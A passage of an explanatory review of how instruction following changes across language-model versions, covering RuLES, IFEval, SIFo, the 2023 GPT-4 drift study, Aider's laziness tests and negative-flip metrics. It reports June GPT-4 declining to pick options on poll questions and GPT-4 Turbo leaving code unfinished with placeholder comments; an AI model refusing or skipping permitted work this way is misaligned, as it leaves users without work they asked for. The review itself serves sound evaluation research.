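| Llama 2 70B | 5.53 | 4.59 | 3.75 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.06 | 4.31 | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.79 | 3.65 | 4.44 | 0.24 |

The base models also lead on requirements, in all five pairs, and irrelevant text can't satisfy a requirement. Prohibitions alone therefore don't explain their scores, though they may have helped, since a model can avoid revealing a secret just by writing something irrelevant. The tiny base version of Gemma 2B scored 7.94 on prohibitions in the Redteam suite, higher than Claude 2.1 (6.73). Across the open models, Mu and colleagues found that prohibition scores had no correlation, or a negative one, with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

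Mu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of post-training used. Both companies trained their chat models on safety-focused data, and they conclude that methods aimed at avoiding harmful output are not enough to make a model follow rules. The results are consistent with this explanation, because a refusal breaks any rule that demands a particular reply. But Mu and colleagues did not test it separately, and the details of the training are unclear from the developers' reports. Not all post-training has this effect. The chat version of Qwen1.5 72B outscored its base model by 7.02 to 6.06, although at 7 billion parameters the base model was ahead.

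### OpenAI's models of 2022

The March 2024 version of RuLES has no scores for the text-davinci models, which were no longer available. Ye, Chen and colleagues had tested them a year earlier in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), along with GPT-3, code-davinci-002 and the first GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 21 data sets covering nine language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or finding the answer to a question in a passage. Their main conclusion was that ability on these tasks "does not increase gradually as the models evolve".

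Most of Ye and colleagues' scores measure whether an answer was right, but their missing scores roughly show which models kept to the expected format. They gave a model no score on a data set if too many of its outputs could not be read as answers. With no worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-001 has no score on six of the 21 data sets, text-davinci-002 on one and text-davinci-003 on none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newest model, has no score on two.

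Both of GPT-3.5 Turbo's missing scores are on English data sets for part-of-speech tagging, where the model has to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. On the same data sets, text-davinci-003 labeled about 75% and 65% of the words correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still missed the format after seeing one worked example, but with three it used the right format and scored 77% and 71%. It could evidently do the task but needed more than a description to answer in the right form. The problem didn't extend to a Chinese data set for the same task, where it produced the expected format.

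GPT-3.5 Turbo also did badly at finding answers in a passage. On one data set, about 27% of its answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 43% for text-davinci-003 and 65% for text-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues explain that a model tuned for chat tends to reply in full sentences, which often contain the right answer but don't match a reference of a few words. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised its score to about 61%. A full-sentence reply fails to follow instructions only if the prompt asked for a bare phrase, so the low score is better evidence of a new style than of weaker instruction following.

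These comparisons are rougher than those in RuLES. Ye and colleagues used at most 1,000 items per data set for text-davinci-001 and -002 but the full sets for the two newer models. They also tried three wordings of each prompt, and results on the passage questions varied by about 15 points between wordings. The original GPT-3 was even more sensitive. When they removed "Answer" from the end of the prompt, it stopped giving usable answers on most of the data sets they tried. A base model needs such cues, and the RuLES setup supplied them by presenting the test as a chat in which the assistant had already agreed to the rules.

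### Labels that contradict habit

When a model gives the wrong label on a test like Ye and colleagues', it may not know the answer or it may not have followed the instruction. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) separates these two causes. It uses nine data sets in which every item has one of two labels, and changes only the "verbalizer", the rule that maps each correct label to the word the model must write.

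Under a natural instruction, the model must label a favorable film review "positive", "1" or "yes". Under a neutral one, it must use an arbitrary word such as "foo" or "lake". Under an unnatural one, it must use "negative", "0" or "no", and the opposite words for an unfavorable review. The model needs the same knowledge each time, so if it does well with natural labels and badly with unnatural ones, it is failing to follow the instruction.

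Li and colleagues tested four model families: OpenAI's GPT models and the openly available Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML. With natural and neutral labels, larger models generally did better, and the gap between the two kinds of label almost disappeared for text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With unnatural labels, larger GPT and Vicuna models still did better than smaller ones, but OPT-IML got worse with size, and Flan-T5 first got worse and then better. These last two families stayed well below the 50% that random guessing would achieve.

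Switching from natural to unnatural labels lowered GPT-4's score by 15.7 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 11.8. GPT-4 still scored higher, but its lead was smaller when the instruction went against the usual labeling. OpenAI released the two snapshots in the same month, so the comparison is between tiers and does not show change from one release to the next.

When Li and colleagues swapped the label names, so that "positive" meant negative, both models averaged about the same as random guessing because they followed the new meanings on some data sets and kept using the ordinary ones on others. On one set of film reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored one point higher with swapped labels than with normal ones, and GPT-4 scored only five points lower. On a set where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, their scores fell by 96 and 99 points to near zero, which with two labels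 means that they used the ordinary meanings almost every time. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on tasks of this kind, but across all nine data sets GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 16.8 points lower than with normal labels, and GPT-4 24.3 points lower.

So the same model could follow an odd instruction almost perfectly on one task and ignore it on another. Comparing two versions on a single such task could show a large gain or a large decline, depending on the task.

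### Instructions that build on one another

*SIFo* extends the comparison to Llama 2 and Llama 3, a step that Meta's published IFEval figures do not cover. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, gave each model a prompt with two to six instructions in which each step depends on the one before. There are 200 prompts for each of four tasks: editing a text, answering questions about a passage and revising it, solving a mathematics problem in stages, and carrying out commands only when security rules allow them. Two RuLES scenarios inspired the security task. These are the percentages of prompts that each Llama model completed, judged by the last instruction:

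| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text modification | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Question answering | 1.5 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| Security rules | 26.0 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 72.5 |

Llama 3 beat Llama 2 on every task in both tiers, with gains of 14.5 to 40.5 points at 70 billion parameters. Some of the improvement reflects greater knowledge or skill, most obviously in mathematics, where a model can follow every instruction and still fail because it miscalculates. But the security task requires little knowledge beyond what is in the prompt, and the larger model's score on it more than doubled from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

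Llama 3 8B also beat Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size, on every task except mathematics. Chen and colleagues call this surprising, but the margins were only six prompts out of 200 in text modification, ten in question answering and five in security rules. Counting individual instructions instead of prompts puts Llama 2 70B ahead in text modification (8.9% to 7.9%) and security rules (71.3% to 69.7%), and Llama 3 8B ahead in mathematics (78.1% to 76.4%).

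Judging a whole sequence by its last instruction also has a weakness, because Chen and colleagues assume that a model can only get the last step right if it got the earlier ones right. In text modification, Llama 3 70B passed the last step in 18% of prompts, each with at least three instructions. If it had followed every instruction in those prompts, it would have averaged at least 0.54 correct steps before its first error across all prompts (0.18 × 3). The reported average is 0.40, so some of its passes must include an earlier step that the scoring program marked as wrong. The gains from Llama 2 to Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters are too large and consistent to be explained by this problem, but it makes the narrow wins of Llama 3 8B over Llama 2 70B uncertain.

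### Less reliable but not less obedient

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, seems to contradict the general picture of improvement. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. (This is a different Zhou from the one who led the work on IFEval.) The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule, each in 15 wordings.

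Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and often gave wrong answers instead. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a loss of reliability because people find a plausible wrong answer harder to catch than a missing one. In their experiment with human participants, people often accepted wrong answers as correct.

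This result concerns correctness rather than instruction following. A model that replies to "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120" with a wrong sum has still done what the prompt asked. A model that declines, or writes text that isn't an answer, has not followed the instruction, but Zhou and colleagues count both replies as avoidant and therefore safer than a wrong sum. Base models tended to write text that wasn't an answer. When post-training replaces such text with a wrong but relevant answer, instruction following improves while reliability, as they define it, gets worse.

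The share of incorrect answers doesn't measure how often a model fails to follow instructions either. One of the tasks gives the model a conference agenda and asks it to shorten each keynote speech by 15 minutes and move the rest of the schedule forward. An answer counts as incorrect whether the model ignored part of the instruction by shortening only one of the two speeches, or shortened both but made an arithmetic error in a starting time.

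The finding most relevant to following instructions is that post-trained models were generally less affected than base models by how a question was phrased, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. The difference was large in the GPT family and smaller in LLaMA.

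## The same model name tested in different months

Neither RuLES nor OpenAI's published comparisons cover GPT-4's first update, in June 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 before and after that update in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Their paper drew wide attention because it found that GPT-4 followed instructions less well after the update, in some cases going from almost always succeeding to almost never succeeding.

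"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same prompts. OpenAI still offered all four under their dated names, so the study compares fixed models, as RuLES does. But anyone who requested plain "gpt-4" moved from the March snapshot to the June one on June 27 without changing their code, and the study shows what changes in behavior they could have encountered.

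### The test of single instructions

Most of the study's tasks, such as medical exam questions and visual puzzles, mix instruction following with knowledge and reasoning. Chen, Zaharia and Zou therefore wrote a separate test with four types of instruction that require little of either:

| Type | Instruction | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Answer yes or no within square brackets | Abstracts of 200 recent papers |
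| Avoiding apologies | Do not say "sorry" or "as an AI model" | 100 sensitive questions |
| Writing constraint | Describe something in words that start or end with a given letter | 20 handwritten prompts |
| Text formatting | Put square brackets around the first letter of each word | The same 200 abstracts |

They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0.1. At that setting the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so chance barely affects the results.

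GPT-4 followed the extraction instruction on 99.5% of the 200 abstracts in March and 0.5% in June. It avoided the forbidden apologies on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. The paper gives examples of new failures for the other two types of instruction. When asked for words about machine learning that end in "n", the June version of GPT-4 listed words about machine learning but ignored the ending. GPT-3.5's scores changed by small amounts in different directions.

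### One habit counted 200 times

The collapse in answer extraction came largely from capitalization. June GPT-4 put its answer in square brackets but consistently capitalized the first letter, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted as a failure. The instruction, as they quote it, doesn't mention capitals. A prompt in another part of the study asks for "[Yes]" or "[No]", so a capital letter would have been correct there.

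The 200 abstracts give a very precise estimate of how often GPT-4 capitalized its answer. But every prompt contained the same instruction and nearly every response failed in the same way, so as evidence about instruction following in general, the result is closer to one observation than to 200. A checker that ignored capitalization would probably have found little or no decline.

For some users it would still have been a total failure. A program that searches replies for exactly "[yes]" would have worked in March and rejected almost everything in June, although its owner could have fixed it in a minute. How much weight such a habit should have in a comparison of versions depends on the test. If IFEval's 25 types of instruction were equally common, falling from 100% to 0% on one type would lower instruction-level accuracy by four points, compared with 25 points in an average over four types.

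The result on apologies is harder to excuse, since the prompt forbade the words, but it also seems to come from a stock phrase. When June GPT-4 refused a sensitive question, it tended to write only a line like "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that", whereas the March snapshot explained its refusal in a paragraph. GPT-4 also refused more often in June. Without the instruction about apologies, it directly answered 5% of these questions, down from 21% in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou suspect that OpenAI had strengthened the model's safety training. The test used questions that a model isn't supposed to answer, so the 19% is weak evidence of how often June GPT-4 would have apologized in reply to harmless requests.

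More cautious training could cause the same kind of failure on ordinary questions. The study included 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, with the instruction to pick the best single option. GPT-4 picked one for 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Not picking an option counts as a failure to follow an instruction by the definition used here, but OpenAI may well have wanted GPT-4 to respond that way.

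### Two instructions at once

A second test suggests that GPT-4 had not become worse at formatting in general by June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked it to edit the first sentences of papers, following one simple instruction at a time: add a comma to each word, remove quotation marks, or capitalize each letter. From March to June, its accuracy changed by −2, +4 and −1 percentage points, respectively.

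When they combined two of the instructions, accuracy fell much more. It dropped by 24 points for removing quotation marks and adding commas, and by 9.2 points for adding commas and capitalizing. If the model's failures on the two instructions were independent, such small changes on single instructions could lower the combined score by three points at most, so something about the combination itself had become harder for the model.

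The typical mistake was to add a comma after every character instead of every word. For the pair with capitalization, the wording may have contributed to this, since one instruction refers to each letter and the other to each word. The March snapshot confused the two less often. This difference is better evidence of a real decline than the collapse in answer extraction, because no change to the checker would make these outputs correct, but it comes from only two pairs of instructions.

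### Better code in the wrong format

The clearest separation of instruction following from ability comes from the programming task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou took 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code and checks the results. The prompt asked for the code only, and they submitted each response exactly as the model wrote it. They then removed any text that wasn't code and submitted it again. These are the percentages that passed:

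| Snapshot | As written | After removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4, June | 10 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2 | 48 |

The June snapshots often put the code between lines of triple quotation marks, which a chat window uses to format code but LeetCode's software can't run. For 30 of the 50 problems, June GPT-4 wrote a program that would have worked without additions the prompt had ruled out. Its programming had improved since March, but it had become worse at following this instruction. GPT-3.5 also became worse at following it, though it had already broken it often in March.

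GPT-4 did better in June than in March on one task, which was to answer complicated questions using an agent, a program that lets a model search Wikipedia step by step. The agent came from LangChain, a software library, and could only read replies in a specific format. GPT-4's final answers exactly matched the reference for 1.2% of the questions in March and 37.8% in June. In the paper's example, March GPT-4 found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the agent reported an error because the reply wasn't in the required format.

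OpenAI may have helped here by training the June models to recognize when a request called for an outside tool and to reply in a format the tool's software could read. That is close to what the agent needed, although nobody has tested whether it caused the gain. GPT-3.5 received the same kind of training, but its exact matches fell by almost nine points.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou conclude that GPT-4 followed fewer user instructions over time and that this partly explains the other changes they saw, but their agent result doesn't fit that conclusion. It is safer to say that GPT-4 got worse at following several of the instructions they tried, stayed about the same on three formatting instructions, and probably got better at producing one format that mattered to developers.

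### Changed behavior or lost capability

The best-known result in the paper's first version came from a different test, in which the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

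Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers do not repeat pre-training for an existing model, but they regularly fine-tune it, which can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's behavior to change from month to month while its capabilities stayed much the same.

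All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June snapshot that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models usually listed the possible divisors without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that all four snapshots were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

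Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers of their own to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If it scored the same on the primes as before, it must have recognized about 70% of the composites in March and nearly all of them in June. Because half the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "prime" or always answered "composite" would score 50%. The June result therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the March score is too high for a model that always answered "prime".

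The two groups used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs uniformly from the test's range of 1,000 to 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and two-thirds end in an even digit or a 5. March GPT-4 could therefore have recognized about 70% of them largely from the last digit.

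Both results can be true, because March GPT-4 seems to have been able to distinguish primes from obvious composites but not from difficult ones. Its method was unreliable even on easy numbers. In one response that Chen, Zaharia and Zou print, it divided 4,323 by 3 and got exactly 1,441, but then reported a remainder and classified 4,323 as prime.

### "Think step by step"

Neither set of composites shows whether GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Besides asking about a number, the prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer. March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, while June GPT-4 usually gave only the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated this part of the experiment and found the same thing. They considered it a side issue because the steps didn't contain real calculations anyway, but it is the main result for instruction following.

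A second mathematical task shows how much the instruction mattered. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. (To find out whether a number is happy, one adds up the squares of its digits, does the same with the result, and continues. The number is happy if this eventually leads to 1.) Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the task with and without the instruction to reason step by step, and obtained these accuracies in percent:

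| Snapshot | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0 | 83.6 | +56.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0 | 35.2 | +3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2 | 30.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6 | 48.2 | +20.6 |

Adding the instruction made almost no difference to June GPT-4's results, as would be expected if the model were ignoring it. Without the instruction, the June snapshot did slightly better than the March one, so its ability to answer directly had not declined. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction and began to benefit from the instruction in June.

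On these prompts, GPT-4 did follow instructions less well in June, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behavior doesn't refute this, because instruction following is a kind of behavior. But they are right that the results do not show a lost ability. In slides for an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was no evidence of a lost ability and that users needed only slightly different prompts. The happy-number results do not test whether a different prompt would have worked, because they include only one wording of the instruction.

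The difference matters less in practice than in theory. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their original reply that people whose prompts had stopped working would get little comfort from learning that another prompt might still work. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the study did not accuse OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose.

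On July 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would keep the March snapshots available until at least June 2024 instead of retiring them in September 2023. It cited customer feedback and promised not to make changes that would affect the output of any dated snapshot.

### Complaints about unfinished work

A second wave of complaints followed the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Users reported that GPT-4 in ChatGPT refused tasks or left them unfinished, especially in programming, where it might write a comment such as "implement method here" instead of the requested code. Digital Trends reported that one user, Rohit Krishnan, had listed several such refusals. Leaving out part of a requested task is a failure to follow instructions, even if the rest is correct.

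On December 8, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints that GPT-4 was "getting lazier". It wrote that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the change was not intentional. In another post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, it added that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. This would explain how complaints could grow while the model stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor had mentioned a simpler possible explanation in the summer, which is that people notice more of a model's limitations the more they use it.

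OpenAI also said that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style, refusals and test scores, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. If so, a small decline from one release to the next need not result from a decision by the developer.

The best measurements come from Aider, a coding assistant that applies a model's edits to a user's files. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a test of 89 tasks, each of which asks the model to move a long piece of code out of a larger structure without shortening it. A program checks, among other things, that the moved code is about as long as the original. Aider ran the test with two formats for describing edits, its older search-and-replace format and unified diffs, a standard way of marking added and deleted lines:

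| Model | Search and replace | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% |

The format affected scores far more than the model did, and which model scored higher depended on the format. The older model was also at a disadvantage because 28% of the files were too large for it to read. With unified diffs, it passed about four-fifths of the tasks it could attempt. GPT-4 Turbo could have matched that rate on the same files only if it had failed nearly all the tasks with larger files.

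The scores also reflect failures other than laziness. With the search-and-replace format, GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12. Many of the other failures may have been faulty edits. On short programming exercises, where there was less to leave out, Aider found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 53% on the first attempt, compared with 46 to 47% for the older GPT-4 snapshots.

OpenAI released an updated preview in January 2024. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) describes it as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February, OpenAI's chief executive gave a similar assurance about ChatGPT, as Nagpaul reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024).

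Aider's results only partly support OpenAI's claim. In Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the January preview scored higher than the November one with search and replace but lower with unified diffs, the format in which both performed best. The April version scored only 34%, the lowest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a clear margin, according to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024). RuLES found almost no difference between the November and January previews, but its short conversations gave models little chance to leave work unfinished.

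### Announced and silent updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not publicly disclose. GPT-4's June 2023 update was not silent by that definition, because OpenAI had announced the date two weeks earlier and named both snapshots. Many users may not have read the announcement.

Users of an undated name don't necessarily receive every release. In early 2024, OpenAI moved the name gpt-3.5-turbo directly from the June 2023 snapshot to the 0125 snapshot, skipping the November one. RuLES found a decline from the November snapshot to 0125, but for users of the undated name, the RuLES score rose from 6.80 to 7.56.

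Outsiders often can't work out which snapshot an undated model name pointed to in a given month. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each undated name pointed to at the time.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) supports OpenAI's promise that dated snapshots stay fixed, though it comes two years after the disputed GPT-4 update. The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months by sending each one the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigned to the possible next tokens. These probabilities shift when someone alters the model or the software that runs it. They detected 37 changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download, and none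 in the 19 OpenAI services they followed.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

A changed answer does not prove that the model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that passed every check one day, but the function it wrote for the same prompt the next day failed one. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but a model can also write different code each time it is given the same prompt, and one attempt a day is too few to tell which explanation is right.

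Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model to show how much apparent change is only noise. Kaplan names the 2023 GPT study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as the closest published precedent. When they put the opinion questions to GPT-3.5 twice, the March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June snapshot to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, so most of that change was real. Noise of this size could not produce GPT-4's falls of 99 and 55 points on single instructions, but it could easily produce the changes of one to four points on simple formatting.

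In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions. He ran each prompt twice a day for a month, using a new chat each time. Two runs on the same day gave an action scores with opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

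Vasilyev identified three changes in the services that were barely visible or not visible in the interface. The largest came when Mistral moved his account to a new version of its chatbot. The chatbot's average confidence rating for its scores of the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments on them grew from an average of 31 characters to 90. Both averages were within the prompt's 100-character limit, so a program that checked only the average length against that limit would have missed the change.

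## Old and new versions compared prompt by prompt

A model's average score can rise after an update even though some prompts that used to work now fail. The averages don't show how many prompts stopped working, so testers have to record each prompt's result under both versions and compare the two.

### Gains minus losses

Each prompt has four possible outcomes. Both versions pass it, both fail it, only the new version passes it (a gain), or only the old version does (a negative flip). Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers. It is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test items. Prompts with the same result under both versions don't affect the difference between the averages, so:

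new accuracy − old accuracy = (gains − negative flips) / number of prompts

Suppose an old version passes 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and its successor gains 40 and loses 29:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 404 | 29 | 433 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 68 | 108 |
| Total | 444 | 97 | 541 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, yet 29 working prompts break. The negative flip rate is 5.4%.

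The averages alone would allow anywhere from 0 to 97 negative flips, since the new version fails 97 prompts. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, we would expect about 78 (433 × 97 / 541). Yan and colleagues divide the actual number by this expected number to get a relative rate, which is 37% in the example. This makes it easier to compare updates at different levels of accuracy, because a model that rarely fails can't have many negative flips.

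In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) instead divide by the number of items that the old version got right, which would give 6.7% here (29 of 433). That figure is more useful to someone who has a set of working prompts and wants to know how many will stop working.

### Why retraining causes negative flips

Negative flips occur even when a model's design and training data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random values used to start training. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If each copy was right on half of the images they disagreed on, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the test images without improving accuracy.

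Networks are trained to have a low average error, and many different settings of a network's weights reach about the same average while making mistakes on different items. Ordinary training doesn't try to preserve the old model's correct answers in the new one. Even when a far more accurate network replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, 3% of the images were negative flips, which AlexNet had classified correctly and the new network got wrong.

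*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, found the same effect in language models. Companies often adapt a base model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which they have to retrain when the base model changes. The study trained adapters for several pairs of old and new base models, using the same training procedure for both versions.

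Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a text continues, rose only from 72.74% with Llama 1 7B to 72.91% with Llama 2 7B. But 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Another 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right, so the result changed on more than a fifth of the questions.

Negative flips were less common when accuracy rose a lot. Between Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 32% to 70%, with negative flips on only 2.5% of questions. This is partly because Phi 1 had fewer correct answers to lose and Phi 1.5 made fewer mistakes.

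A prompt can also stop working because the new model follows instructions more closely. *Prompt Migration* (2025), about moving a company's search software to newer models, cites a warning in OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 that prompts written for other models may not work at first, because GPT-4.1 follows stated instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. If the old model supplied a rule that the user never wrote down, the new one can break the user's software while doing exactly what the prompt asks. IFEval would not count this as a failure, because it checks only explicit instructions.

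### Microsoft's comparison of three families

The most detailed prompt-by-prompt evidence on instruction following comes from Microsoft's *EUREKA* study of September 2024. Balachandran and colleagues ran nine models on all 541 IFEval prompts, three times each, with the temperature set to zero. They averaged the three runs and used strict scoring. Three pairs of models show a change from an older to a newer generation:

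| Older model | Newer model | Whole prompts, % | Single instructions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106-preview | GPT-4o 2024-05-13 | 75.1 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 → 80.7 | 84.4 → 86.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5 → 81.8 | 86.9 → 87.4 |

GPT-4o passed about 36 more of the 541 whole prompts than its older counterpart, Llama 3.1 about 18 more and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two more. Only the Llama pair compares models from the same tier. The GPT comparison also leaves out the two GPT-4 Turbo snapshots released in between. The other three models had no older counterpart in the test. Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.9% on whole prompts, Mistral Large 2407 77.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 75.6%.

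The score of 77.3 for Llama 3 70B matches the one Alibaba published, but the 80.7 for Llama 3.1 70B is 2.4 points below the strict score in the Sabiá-3 technical report. Differences between testing setups can therefore be almost as large as the 3.4-point difference between the two Llama releases, so it is better to compare versions within one study.

Balachandran and colleagues then divided the results into IFEval's nine categories of instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total was almost the same as Claude 3 Opus's because gains in some categories offset declines in four: format, language, punctuation and "combination", which covers requests for two separate responses or for repeating the request before answering it. GPT-4o scored lower than the GPT-4 Turbo preview only in format.

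Results on individual prompts changed even more. In the Claude pair, negative flips exceeded 5% in six of the nine categories and reached about 10% for combination. IFEval has 65 prompts with a combination instruction, so that 10% is only six or seven prompts. But losses above 5% in most categories are hard to attribute to a single odd instruction. Since the total barely changed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have gained about as many prompts as it lost.

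In the GPT pair, the gains were 37.9% for punctuation, 14.6% for upper and lower case, and 10.8% for combination. The punctuation category contains only one type of instruction, a ban on commas, which appears in 66 prompts. GPT-4o followed it in 25 prompts where the older model had failed. If GPT-4o also followed the other instructions in those prompts, avoiding commas would account for up to 4.6 of its 6.7 points of improvement. This helps users who want no commas, but it makes the total weaker evidence of general improvement.

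GPT-4o's losses were mainly in length limits and letter case. Case was also among the categories with the largest gains, and its average score did not fall. In the Llama pair, only length limits had notable losses, while the newer version got much better at following instructions about the language of the response. In all three families, both versions failed about 10% of the examples with length, keyword or case instructions.

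The study repeated the comparison on Kitab, a test that asks for an author's books that meet a condition, such as a title ending in a certain letter. Balachandran and colleagues measured what share of the listed books met the condition, and what share of the right books the model listed. They counted a query as better or worse if the score changed by at least ten points. These are the percentages of queries:

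| Family | Condition met: better | Condition met: worse | Completeness: better | Completeness: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 24.1 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT | 26.4 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Llama | 22.2 | 16.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |

GPT-4o kept to the condition more often than its predecessor but tended to leave out more of the right books. Kitab is weaker evidence than IFEval about instruction following, because a model also has to know the books. By the first measure, every family improved on more queries than it got worse on, but each still got worse on at least one query in six.

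### Flips between identical runs

Some of these flips happen by chance. Even at temperature zero, a model may answer the same prompt differently because of small rounding differences in the calculation or because the provider runs it on different hardware. To measure this variation, Balachandran and colleagues ran each of 150 sampled IFEval prompts three times per model. The last column below is calculated from their results.

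| Model | Prompts with differing outcomes, % | Average score (standard error) | Negative flips between two identical runs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 83.3 (0.0) | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 0.0 | 75.3 (0.0) | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.7 | 80.2 (0.2) | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 | 80.7 (0.4) | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 81.8 (0.4) | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.3 | 83.3 (0.7) | 1.1 |
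| GPT-4o 2024-05-13 | 5.3 | 84.2 (0.6) | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106-preview | 9.3 | 78.7 (1.2) | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 78.2 (0.4) | 4.7 |

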